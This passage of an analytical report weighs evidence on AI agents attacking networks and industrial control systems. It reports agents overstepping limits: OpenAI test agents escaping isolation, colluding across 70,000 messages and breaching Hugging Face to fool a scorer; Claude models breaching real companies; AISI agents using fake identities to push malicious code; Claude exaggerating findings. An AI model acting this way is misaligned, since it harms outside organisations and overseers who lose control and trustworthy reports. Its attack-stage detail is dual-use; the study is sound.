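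Changing the network during an attack would hinder an AI agent because the agent spends hours learning about the network, and each change can make some of what it has learned out of date. If the agent has found a way into a server and the defender then closes the port, the agent has to start looking again. An automated defender can also react within seconds at any hour, while a small utility may have nobody on duty at night.

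But the range of 0% to 55% is very wide, and at the top of it more than half of the attacks succeeded despite an active defender. How well active defence works evidently depends on the network and its setup, so having a defender doesn't by itself show that a site is safe. The company also makes the technology it was testing, and argues in its post that only defence at machine speed can answer attacks at machine speed. An independent team would need to repeat the tests, ideally with attackers as capable as the Astra models, before the figures could count as strong evidence.

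A defender at a power station or waterworks would probably have less freedom than one on an office network, because closing a port on a control network could cut operators off from the equipment they run, while closing one on an office server may stop a few people from working for an hour. An operator might therefore let an automated defender raise alarms in the control network but not change anything there, in which case the success rates from tests where it could act freely would no longer apply.

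### What Zero Energy adds under the six conditions

Zero Energy clearly meets the condition that no human makes a decision between setting the goal and getting the result. It also meets the condition that the numbers of attempts and successes are known. The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, and the only other run ended because of a fault unrelated to the models.

It does not test entry from outside. AISI intended the models to get past the company's outward-facing machines, but the router error allowed them to bypass these machines. Mathur says AISI plans to isolate the network better in the next version and to start models both outside and inside it, which should show how well the models can break in.

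Whether administrator access to a Windows domain counts as control of the system that runs the service is open to interpretation. In an organisation that does all its work on office systems, such as a benefits agency, an attacker with that access to the right domain may be able to reach the payment system. At a utility, the attacker would still be in the IT network and would have to cross into OT. No simulated network can meet the condition that the target be a real operator.

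The evidence is weakest for networks with active defenders. Zero Energy was hardened but not actively defended. In the Alias Robotics tests, a defender did respond, and attackers' success rates ranged from zero to more than half. An independent test with a strong model, a competent security team and a published number of runs would be much better evidence about defended sites than another perfect score on an unmonitored network.

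## Tests on industrial control equipment and on attack planning

Zero Energy contained no industrial equipment, so it could not show whether a model that takes over an office network can then control a plant. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company that does much of its work for the US government, published a test of this step on 6 October 2026. AI models met all eight objectives in a laboratory with real controllers and a robotic arm, but people approved their riskier actions. In a study by the cybersecurity company Frenos, three commercial models wrote workable plans for attacks on water and power systems in about 90% of attempts. Frenos did not try the plans on any real site.

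### Reaching equipment, operating it and causing a chosen effect

An attack on an industrial site can require three abilities. The first is reaching the equipment, which means gaining access to a point on the network from which a controller will accept messages. The second is operating the equipment, which means sending a command that it obeys, such as one to start a motor. The third is causing a chosen physical effect, which means bringing the whole process into a particular state, such as a flooded pumping station, while safety systems and staff work to prevent it.

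At some sites, being able to operate the equipment is almost enough to cause the effect an attacker wants. Opening a breaker cuts the power, so the attackers in Ukraine needed little more than the operators' own controls for the last step. In a chemical plant, a single hostile command may only trigger an automatic shutdown. A test in which a model starts and stops a motor is therefore better evidence about whether it could cause a short power cut than about whether it could cause an explosion.

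### A laboratory with real equipment

Booz Allen ran its test in Chantilly, Virginia, on an isolated network that stood in for a factory. The network had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The equipment came from several manufacturers, and the network had separate office, intermediate and production zones, according to *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. Cooling Tower, by contrast, was entirely simulated.

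Booz Allen declined to name the models. InfoCom, citing The Register, says there were two, both from leading providers. Without the names, an outside team can't repeat the test with the same models, and readers can't tell whether an ordinary customer could have used them.

The models received little information. Help Net Security reports that the operators gave them only subnet boundaries (the ranges of network addresses they were to work in), while InfoCom reports that they also got general directions. Both say the models had no source code or engineering documents. Even a list of address ranges saves an attacker some work, because a real intruder has to discover where the industrial network begins. But an intruder with months to spare could steal the engineering documents that the models lacked.

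### From the perimeter to the control zone

In one run, a model went from the network perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. It is less clear whether the model itself broke through the perimeter. Help Net Security counts the time from the model "breaching the perimeter". Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, says the models started from "a perimeter compromise", which could mean that the testers had already given them access. If so, the run began with assumed compromise, as the tests on AISI's ranges did.

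Sixteen minutes is far shorter than the quickest Zero Energy run, which took more than five hours. But Zero Energy was hardened, while the models on Booz Allen's testbed relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, the languages in which machines exchange commands. The testbed had firewalls, separate zones and endpoint protection, but it was not hardened, because it still used default passwords. It may resemble many working plants.

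The figure also comes from a single run, and typical runs may have been much slower, as they were on Zero Energy. Help Net Security concludes that 16 minutes leaves defenders working at human speed almost no time to respond. That is reasonable for a plant in the testbed's condition, but an operator who had removed the default passwords beforehand would probably have had longer.

### Operating controllers, screens and a robotic arm

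Once the models reached the equipment, they often didn't need to exploit a software flaw to operate it. Many industrial devices do little to check who is sending a command, and InfoCom reports that most of the agents took advantage of this by using the devices' native protocols and ordinary operating commands.

An attack is harder when it requires a flaw in the controller. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt existing exploits to PLCs. They disabled controllers and ran their own code on them, but this required heavy input from the researchers and more than $500 in model usage charges. TechRadar judges this impractical for criminals. Booz Allen's models wrote working exploits, but weak checks on commands and passwords probably helped them at least as much as their skill at writing exploits.

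In the test of the SCADA platform, a model recovered from a mistake. It first edited the wrong version of the operators' interface, and nothing changed on the displays. It then examined the live connections, worked out which version the control room was using and took over the whole screen. The International AI Safety Report had said in February that agents failed to recover from simple errors without human help. One recovery in a laboratory does not show how often the models manage it, but the study repeatedly found that they could change methods after a failure.

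The same model found that one SCADA gateway already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. It concluded that it could send commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. This was the model's inference, as *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out. No operator was deceived. An operator would notice a full-screen takeover at once. To show believable false readings, the model would also have to know how the plant normally behaves and keep the readings consistent with one another throughout the deception.

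The model also came across a protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, and identified it as critical to safety. It found a possible way to pose as another device that the relay was trying to contact. Help Net Security describes this as a path that could lead to control under the right conditions, not as a completed attack. A real attack on a relay would be serious because relays help keep a wrong command from damaging equipment.

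The test on the robotic arm produced the clearest physical result. An agent found the arm's programming interface, gained administrator rights, mapped its protected zones and limits of movement, and then moved it in a controlled way. This was a chosen physical effect of a sort, but the agent was not trying to get past the safety limits it had mapped. According to InfoCom, the study includes a warning that the consequences at a real site would depend on the site's architecture, equipment and engineering safeguards, and on the attacker's access.

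### What the human approvals mean for autonomy

The runs were semi-autonomous because the models had to ask for approval before taking certain actions. Accounts differ on which ones. Help Net Security reports that the models paused before anything physical happened. If that was the only approval required, a model could have reached the control zone without a human decision. InfoCom and Eurasia Review both report that people also approved every exploit, in which case people may have taken part in the attack from its first stages.

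If the operators approved every request without comment, the models would probably have got as far without them. But refusing some requests would have made the operators partly responsible for the success. For example, an exploit can crash its target device, so an operator who rejects a clumsy one may save the run. Neither Help Net Security nor InfoCom reports how many requests the operators refused.

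Any laboratory that lets an AI agent command real machinery has good reason to keep a person in charge, since a robotic arm can injure someone and a motor drive is expensive. AISI didn't need approvals on its ranges because nothing there could break. Testers could combine real equipment with full autonomy by giving the supervisor only an emergency stop. The agent would then choose every action itself, and the testers could count each use of the stop as a failed run.

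### Which protections slowed or stopped the models

Firewalls, endpoint protection and the divisions between network zones slowed the models, flagged unusual activity or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. When such a setting is a physical switch on the machine, an intruder cannot turn it over the network.

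The models met every objective, so none of these protections stopped them permanently. Often the models changed method or found another route. But a delay is more useful at a plant where a security team is watching, and neither press account of the protections mentions such a team. The protections produced some warnings, but the test doesn't show whether a competent team would have acted on them in time.

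The warnings may also have become rarer as an attack went on. InfoCom reports that the agents were less noticeable when they used native protocols and trusted connections. A command sent through the SCADA gateway looks much like one from an operator. Booz Allen therefore recommends that plants monitor changes to controllers and to the process itself, separate networks more strictly, and limit remote access. It also advises them to keep tested backups of controller programs and practise restoring them, which would shorten an outage if an attack succeeded.

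### How much weight the result can bear

Help Net Security gives neither the number of runs nor a failure rate, and without them a score of eight objectives out of eight is little evidence of reliability. An agent that fails most of its attempts could still meet all eight if it had enough tries. With a 40% success rate and five tries at each objective, it would have about a 92% chance of meeting any one objective at least once (1 − 0.6^5) and a slightly better than even chance of meeting all eight. If Booz Allen allowed only one attempt per objective, the result would be much stronger evidence, though the true success rate could still be well below 100%, as with the perfect score on Zero Energy.

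Booz Allen chose both the network and the objectives, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises a team that customers can hire to monitor industrial networks. The company also launched a product meant to counter autonomous AI attackers five weeks before the factory study appeared. Booz Allen calls its findings preliminary. None of this makes them wrong, but it does make independent replication more important, as Eurasia Review also argues.

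Alongside the product launch, Booz Allen (2026) announced that it had tested 18 American and Chinese models in a separate study and confirmed that a leading one can carry out an intrusion without human guidance, from first access to full control of a network. The claim is plausible, given that models in Zero Energy took over a well-protected network once they were inside. But controlling a network is different from controlling a physical process, and in the factory study, which used real machines, people approved the models' actions.

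A government testbed could provide more independent evidence. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents in power systems and other operational technology. It extends an earlier Livermore testbed so that testers can run dynamic evaluations, according to the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Stormbreaker would be well suited to measuring how often an agent succeeds against the same equipment under the same rules.

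### Rebuilding an attack on a simulated water plant

Earlier work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, shows how much an AI system can speed up a long industrial attack when people do the preparation. Its system, ALOHA, adapts attacks to particular hardware and software so that defenders can find gaps in their security. PNNL tested it on a simulated water treatment plant at a facility it manages for the US government's cybersecurity agency. PNNL (2026) reports that an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, whereas rebuilding such an attack would typically have taken weeks.

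The attack averaged less than two minutes a step. The test, in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic says the researchers had prepared tools for it. The tools probably account for much of the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, had a time horizon of only 16 minutes on AISI's narrow tasks, so Sonnet 4 is unlikely to have managed a hundred-step attack unaided. The model did show some flexibility by switching to another method when one of the tools failed.

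The test is good evidence of how quickly ALOHA can reconstruct an attack, which is useful to defenders who want to rehearse against a realistic attack every week instead of once a year. It is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do, because ALOHA had help from people who knew the test environment, whereas an attacker has to find a route through an unfamiliar plant. The three-hour run also took place on a simulated plant, so it does not show that the same steps would produce a chosen effect at a waterworks with working safety systems and staff on duty.

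### Industrial knowledge in a contest

AI agents have also competed with people at industrial security puzzles. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that entered a 48-hour contest organised by Dragos, with more than 1,000 teams. The agent solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished sixth, according to its maker, Alias Robotics. The challenges covered industrial protocols, devices' built-in software, attacks on PLCs and ways to manipulate operator screens.

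The score shows an agent could already apply a good deal of specialist industrial knowledge in 2025. But contest organisers make sure each puzzle has an answer, and a team can fail one puzzle and still solve the next. In an intrusion, one stage the agent can't get past ends the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the contest in terms of analysing malicious software, examining network traffic and reverse-engineering programs, which are everyday tasks for defenders. The contest therefore tested knowledge an agent would need to operate industrial equipment, but not whether the agent could reach that equipment or what would happen to a physical process afterwards.

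### Attack plans that nobody carried out

Frenos measured planning on a much larger scale, running 16,980 tests of ten models on water treatment and electricity distribution. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides these into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs, which made up about 3% of the total. The widely quoted figure of about 90% refers to the complete plans.

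Three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. If Frenos divided the plans evenly, each model wrote about 250, and chance alone could explain the differences among the top three. Yeni Şafak reported far lower scores for open-weight models, 36.2% for the best foreign one and 5.2% for the best American one. Press reports of the study disagree about which models scored around 90% and which scored between 17.9% and 31.9%. Frenos has withheld the models' names, so the ranking is best treated as provisional.

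The scores don't establish Yeni Şafak's interpretation that the difference between commercial and open-weight models is a sign of gaps in their safeguards. A model may score badly because it refuses to help or because it doesn't know enough about water plants. If Frenos counted refusals as failures, the three best models refused at most about one attempt in ten, which would suggest that their safeguards did little to prevent this kind of planning.

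An intrusion takes much more than a plan that an assessor judges workable. Frenos gave the models information about their targets, but an attacker has to collect it, and some of what the attacker collects will be wrong or out of date. The models also sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and these mistakes matter more in a real attack than in a written plan. A plan may correctly call for logging in to a gateway and then changing a controller's settings, but whoever carries it out needs a working password. The attack on the Monterrey water utility got no further than the gateway login.

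In Booz Allen's SCADA test, the model first tried to change the operators' interface. That idea would have looked sound in a written plan, but the model changed the wrong version and it had no effect. The model succeeded because it could see the result and try again, which someone writing a plan can't do. The quality of a plan may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent performs, and an agent with a mediocre plan could do well if it corrects itself quickly. Good plans would still help people who know how to break into networks but have little experience of industrial sites.

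Frenos also stressed that its research did not show AI systems choosing targets by themselves or carrying out attacks without human direction. The study tested planning for all three abilities, from reaching the equipment to affecting the process, but its score for complete plans does not measure whether a model has any of those abilities.

### The industrial tests and the six conditions

Booz Allen's test comes closer than any of the simulated networks to meeting the condition that the attacker control the system that runs the service. The models moved real equipment and changed what a working SCADA platform displayed. But no customers depended on the factory, and none of the objectives required the models to cause a harmful effect that safety systems were trying to prevent.

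The test does not meet the condition that no human makes decisions along the way, because people approved some or all of the critical actions. It may meet the condition of entry from outside, depending on who breached the perimeter in the 16-minute run and how much the address ranges revealed. Automatic protections were running, but there is no sign that a defender responded, so the test provides little evidence on active defence. The testbed did not belong to a real operator. Frenos reports its number of attempts, but these were attempts at planning. The number is missing for Booz Allen.

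The results from Zero Energy and from Booz Allen's factory network suggest that a complete attack on a poorly protected plant is feasible. They don't give a success rate for such an attack, because the tests used different models and networks, and each left out something the other included. Neither test covered crossing from a hardened office network into a hardened control network while a security team watches both, which would be the hardest part of an attack on a well-defended utility.

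## AI agents on real networks, in authorised tests and in test accidents

AI agents have also attacked the networks of working organisations, sometimes with permission and sometimes by accident during a test. In the largest accident, in July 2026, about 700 agents running on OpenAI models, without being told to, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion shows that AI agents can break into a real company from outside without human direction, but not how often they would succeed or how well they would do against a well-defended utility.

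### Ten professionals and an AI agent on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and ten security professionals on the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines and was in normal use. The professionals each spent up to ten hours looking for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The researchers built their own agent, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among several copies of a language model and checks their findings before submitting them. They also tested six existing agents. Three of those found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled early.

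Each participant earned points for how serious its findings were and how much technical skill they took.

| Participant | Rank (of 15) | Findings submitted | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

One version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, about what a professional charges. The widely quoted figure of $18 an hour is for another version, which came seventh.

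The agents also submitted more invalid findings than the ten professionals, eight of whom submitted none. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had actually sent it back to the login page. In a long intrusion, a mistake like that could lead an agent to spend hours on an approach that can't work.

ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical screens and missed a serious flaw that eight professionals found through one. But it got into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers blocked the page. ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on, while the best professionals used the weaknesses they found to get further into the network. The contest rewarded finding many separate weaknesses, so it gives only limited evidence about whether ARTEMIS could have used one of them to reach a goal.

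The university's rules required firewalls on its machines and intrusion detection on the more sensitive ones, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Every participant also received a student-level account. All ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a machine, so a skilled person could get into parts of this network in a day. The test is best read as a comparison of agents with people on a live network whose defenders largely held back. It used models from 2025, and those of late 2026 would probably do better.

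### AISI's test on its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which several newer models attacked a staging copy of the cloud platform that its researchers use. Engineers use the copy to try out changes. It held no real data, but its detection systems matched those of the live platform. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that such a researcher shouldn't be able to read.

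For less than £150, one model found a five-step way to do this that ended with access to other users' data. AISI's engineers had not known about the underlying mistake and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the route, so the result supports Zero Energy's suggestion that a model can find its own way through a network whose builders tried to secure it.

The exercise also provides rare evidence on detection. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one picked up some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. AISI does not describe anyone trying to stop the agent, so it is unclear whether those alerts would have been enough. AISI also does not report the number of attempts, and the exercise assumed the attacker already had initial access. AISI says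 a British government cyber centre has published a similar case study, carried out with AISI's help.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym with some safeguards off. In this test, a model has to attack a program through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Agents given such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, left the test environment and reached the public internet.

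METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

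The agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, because they guessed it might hold material about the test. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

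The agents got in by using logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and exploiting flaws in how the company processed uploaded datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process those datasets. They gained full control of at least one production machine and administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of servers managed as one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

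OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face said in a later timeline that they spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took slightly longer than 13 hours, but that time isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure, because hundreds of agents were working in parallel at Hugging Face.

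That parallel work may be the most important difference from the tests on ranges. When one agent found working logins, it posted them for the others. The next day the same agent found a way to extract data from a server. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents stopped their other work to build on it. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A group needs only one member to succeed at each stage. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding the way in, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.9% (1 − 0.99^700). In practice the chances are not independent, since agents running on the same model tend to get stuck at the same place. Hundreds of agents also generate far more activity than one, which makes them easier to detect if a defender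 is watching.

### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face was monitoring its systems, at least to some extent. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them with detecting the agents. The agents had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend before the system detected them. The company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. It later improved its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that this had not happened reliably before.

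Hugging Face detected and removed a large group of AI agents, but only after they had taken private data and credentials. It found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It is unclear whether the agents would have done this, since they were looking for information about a test. The attack had also weakened considerably before Hugging Face shut them out. METR found that many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July for reasons it could not establish.

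OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible, connecting them with the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, a week after it ended. Its monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June about agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but decided they did not need to stop the test. A second alert, on 5 July, led them to take a compromised system offline, and cyber tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

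By then agents had also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They had started inside it, so the incident did not test whether they could break in, but the target was a real technology company with a security team. Once the team took the alerts of 19 July seriously, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and closed known ways back in during the first hours of the next day. The case also shows that a monitored network is not always actively defended. In June an alarm went off and a person read it, but thought the activity was part of a harmless test.

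Most of these details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident was portrayed. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, mostly with the help of AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves, and assessing the extent of the damage was outside their remit. Hugging Face confirmed the extent of the damage through its own investigation, which reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. It had described the intrusion as the work of an autonomous AI system before anyone knew whose system it was. The developer, the victim and an outside investigator agree on the main facts, which makes the case much better documented than most intrusions.

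### Break-ins at other organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations after reaching the internet from or through a test environment run by another company. A law firm's alert, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic examined, or about one in 23,500. This is not a success rate, because the models were assigned fictional targets and most of them probably never tried to enter an outside system.

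Claude models that had been given hacking exercises carried them out against the wrong targets, which they mistook for part of the simulation (Mexico Business News, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*). The three models behaved differently once they saw evidence that the targets were real (Paganini, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, 2026). The break-ins went back to April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed them (State of AI, *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, 2026).

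Meta has had a similar accident. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three incidents make four, so the fifth would be Meta's. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, traces some of the summer's accidents to practice networks that turned out to be connected to the real internet. He says Irregular, the company behind the FrontierCyber tests, built them, and accuses it of not saying how serious the problem was.

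More cases came to light in the autumn. India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, said several AI developers had told it that models under test had reached live systems at Indian organisations. The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms* reports that the models read business records, including personal data, using passwords and keys that the organisations had left exposed. The agency did not name the organisations, none of which had detected the intrusions. OpenAI has also apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website, according to The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents accessed confidential Indian business records, CERT-In says*.

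In November the US software company WorkOS reported that an AI agent had taken customer records from one of its internal sales tools. A security researcher came forward and said they had been testing ARTEX, an AI hacking tool (unrelated to the university study's ARTEMIS), when it left its test environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. WorkOS noticed five days later, when the agent began retrieving records in bulk and the number of queries jumped. An agent that copied the records slowly might have gone unnoticed for longer.

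### AISI's incident and the attempts that failed

AISI also had a test accident. Its *Incident Report* is the most useful account for judging success rates because it includes failures. The report covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

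Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, so under these conditions it went beyond its task in about a fifth of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The actions were not independent, since most belonged to a single long effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one of them to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files to strangers, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one file opened it safely in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

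Simulated networks leave out this kind of deception, and an agent that is good at it would have an easier time getting in from outside. AISI's agents tried hard to deceive people who were paying attention, and failed. A handful of attempts on software volunteers, who are used to strangers offering them code, can't show how an agent would do against several hundred busy employees at a power company.

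AISI's security team detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when an agent sent data out through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Here too, the agents were not particularly stealthy, and people acted quickly once they noticed, stopping every run within an hour of the alert.

### What the accidents can prove

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, whose network nobody had set up for them to attack, without anyone at OpenAI choosing their next step. Until then, a sceptic could argue that agents succeeded only because the builders of a test range had left them a route, or that success in simulations might not carry over to real companies, which are messier. Models have improved since the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in it, failed on Zero Energy, but both of the later Astra models solved it.

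The accidents are much weaker evidence about defended sites, mainly because of how the targets were chosen. Several of the agents got in with logins that somebody had left in public view. An agent that can attack anything on the internet will tend to end up in the systems that are easiest to enter, whereas an attacker who wants to shut down a particular waterworks has to get into that one, however well it is defended.

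Hugging Face was also unusually exposed because its business depends on automatically processing files from strangers, and the agents used this to get in. A power company has no reason to run uploads from the public on machines close to its control systems.

Little is known about the defences of most of the other victims. Two of Anthropic's three organisations and all of the Indian ones failed to notice an intruder, which suggests nobody was watching the systems closely, so these break-ins are better evidence about undefended networks than defended ones. Hugging Face and AISI, which had working detection, stopped the agents within days.

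Almost no published account gives the number of attempts. OpenAI says its agents tried a variety of other attacks that failed, but does not say how many or against whom. The true number of break-ins is probably higher than the published number, because the public knows only about cases that a developer or a victim found and chose to report. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own only after OpenAI had disclosed one, more than three months after the earliest Anthropic incident. With both failures and successes missing from the record, the true success rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

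Independent investigators could fill in some of these gaps. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR says they would need, including complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models again in similar situations. Repeated runs would be especially valuable because one success doesn't show how often the models would succeed. Investigators would have to do these runs against a copy of the victim's network, with the victim's help.

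### Whether any of the targets was critical infrastructure

None of the identified targets was a power company, a waterworks or a hospital, and no agent is known to have reached operational technology. Hugging Face is very important to AI developers, but a country could do without it for a week. The university network and WorkOS's sales tool are even further from what is usually listed as critical infrastructure. The organisations in India and in Anthropic's disclosure remain unnamed, so they could include an essential service.

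The Australian government website has the strongest claim to being critical infrastructure. The American and British lists include government, so a site that people need to receive health care or benefits could qualify. But an agent that reads records through such a site does not necessarily control the system that approves and pays claims. OpenAI confirmed in its apology that its agent hacked the site, but not that the agent could have stopped the service.

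### The evidence from real networks and the six conditions

The Hugging Face case meets the condition of entry from outside better than any of the simulations or laboratory tests. The agents started with no access to the company beyond what they could find on the internet, and they found their own way in. The two authorised tests don't meet it, because the university gave its testers accounts and AISI's agent started inside the platform.

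It also meets the condition that no human makes a decision during the attack. The people at OpenAI set a different goal, and the agents chose the target, divided the work and continued without approval. Other attacks on real companies in 2025 and 2026 had a criminal or a state behind them, which makes it harder to tell which decisions people made and which the AI made.

The target, Hugging Face, was also a real operator, with its own staff, customers and equipment built up over time. It is less clear whether the agents controlled the system that runs its service. They had administrator-level access to parts of the production infrastructure and could create their own programs there. But they did not take the site down or change what it offered the public, and OpenAI describes their access to one of the clusters as read-only.

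The Hugging Face case only partly meets the condition of active defence. The company's detection worked and its staff responded, but the agents had most of a weekend before anyone shut them out. At the university, the defenders let the testers through. The clearest cases of people stopping an agent in the act come from AISI's incident, but those agents never got far enough to face a company's security team.

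The accidents provide almost no evidence on the last condition, a known number of attempts and successes. AISI counted its runs, but it had not asked the agents to break into anything outside the test. The Hugging Face case is one success from an unknown number of attempts, and no one has yet tested the same group of agents against a second company under the same conditions.

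## Attack campaigns in which AI did most of the work

Criminals and state-backed hackers have used AI agents against hundreds of organisations since August 2026. By the end of November, the European Commission, Britain and Canada had each said that attackers used AI tools against their systems. None of their accounts shows an AI system breaking into an infrastructure organisation without a human making a decision during the attack, and they have rarely said whether a person or the AI chose each step. The campaign with the fullest public description of how people and AI divided the work dates from 2025.

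### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write programs and run commands. It traced the activity to what it says is a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

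The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). The hackers told Claude it was doing routine security testing and gave it small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude scanned networks, wrote exploit code, tested weaknesses and sorted the stolen passwords and data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work human hackers would normally do. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report treated this case as the most automated then known.

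People still made the main decisions. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* quotes Anthropic's count of four to six "critical decision points" that required a human. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* quotes Anthropic's report, which describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system. That system split the attack into tasks, tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next, while Claude carried out the tasks on the operators' instructions. Ordinary software did some of the work that agents were bad at in 2025, such as keeping track of an attack's progress.

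GTG-1002's campaign was semi-autonomous. The 80–90% figure is a poor measure of who was in charge, because scanning a network can take thousands of commands while approving the use of a stolen password takes one.

The campaign also mostly failed. The attackers got into a small number of their targets, which Anthropic did not name. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, including passwords. A person checking an invented password could quickly discard it, but an agent working alone could waste hours on one. Financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies are all in sectors the US lists as critical infrastructure, but Anthropic's account does not show whether the attackers got into any of them.

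### What the critics of Anthropic's account doubted

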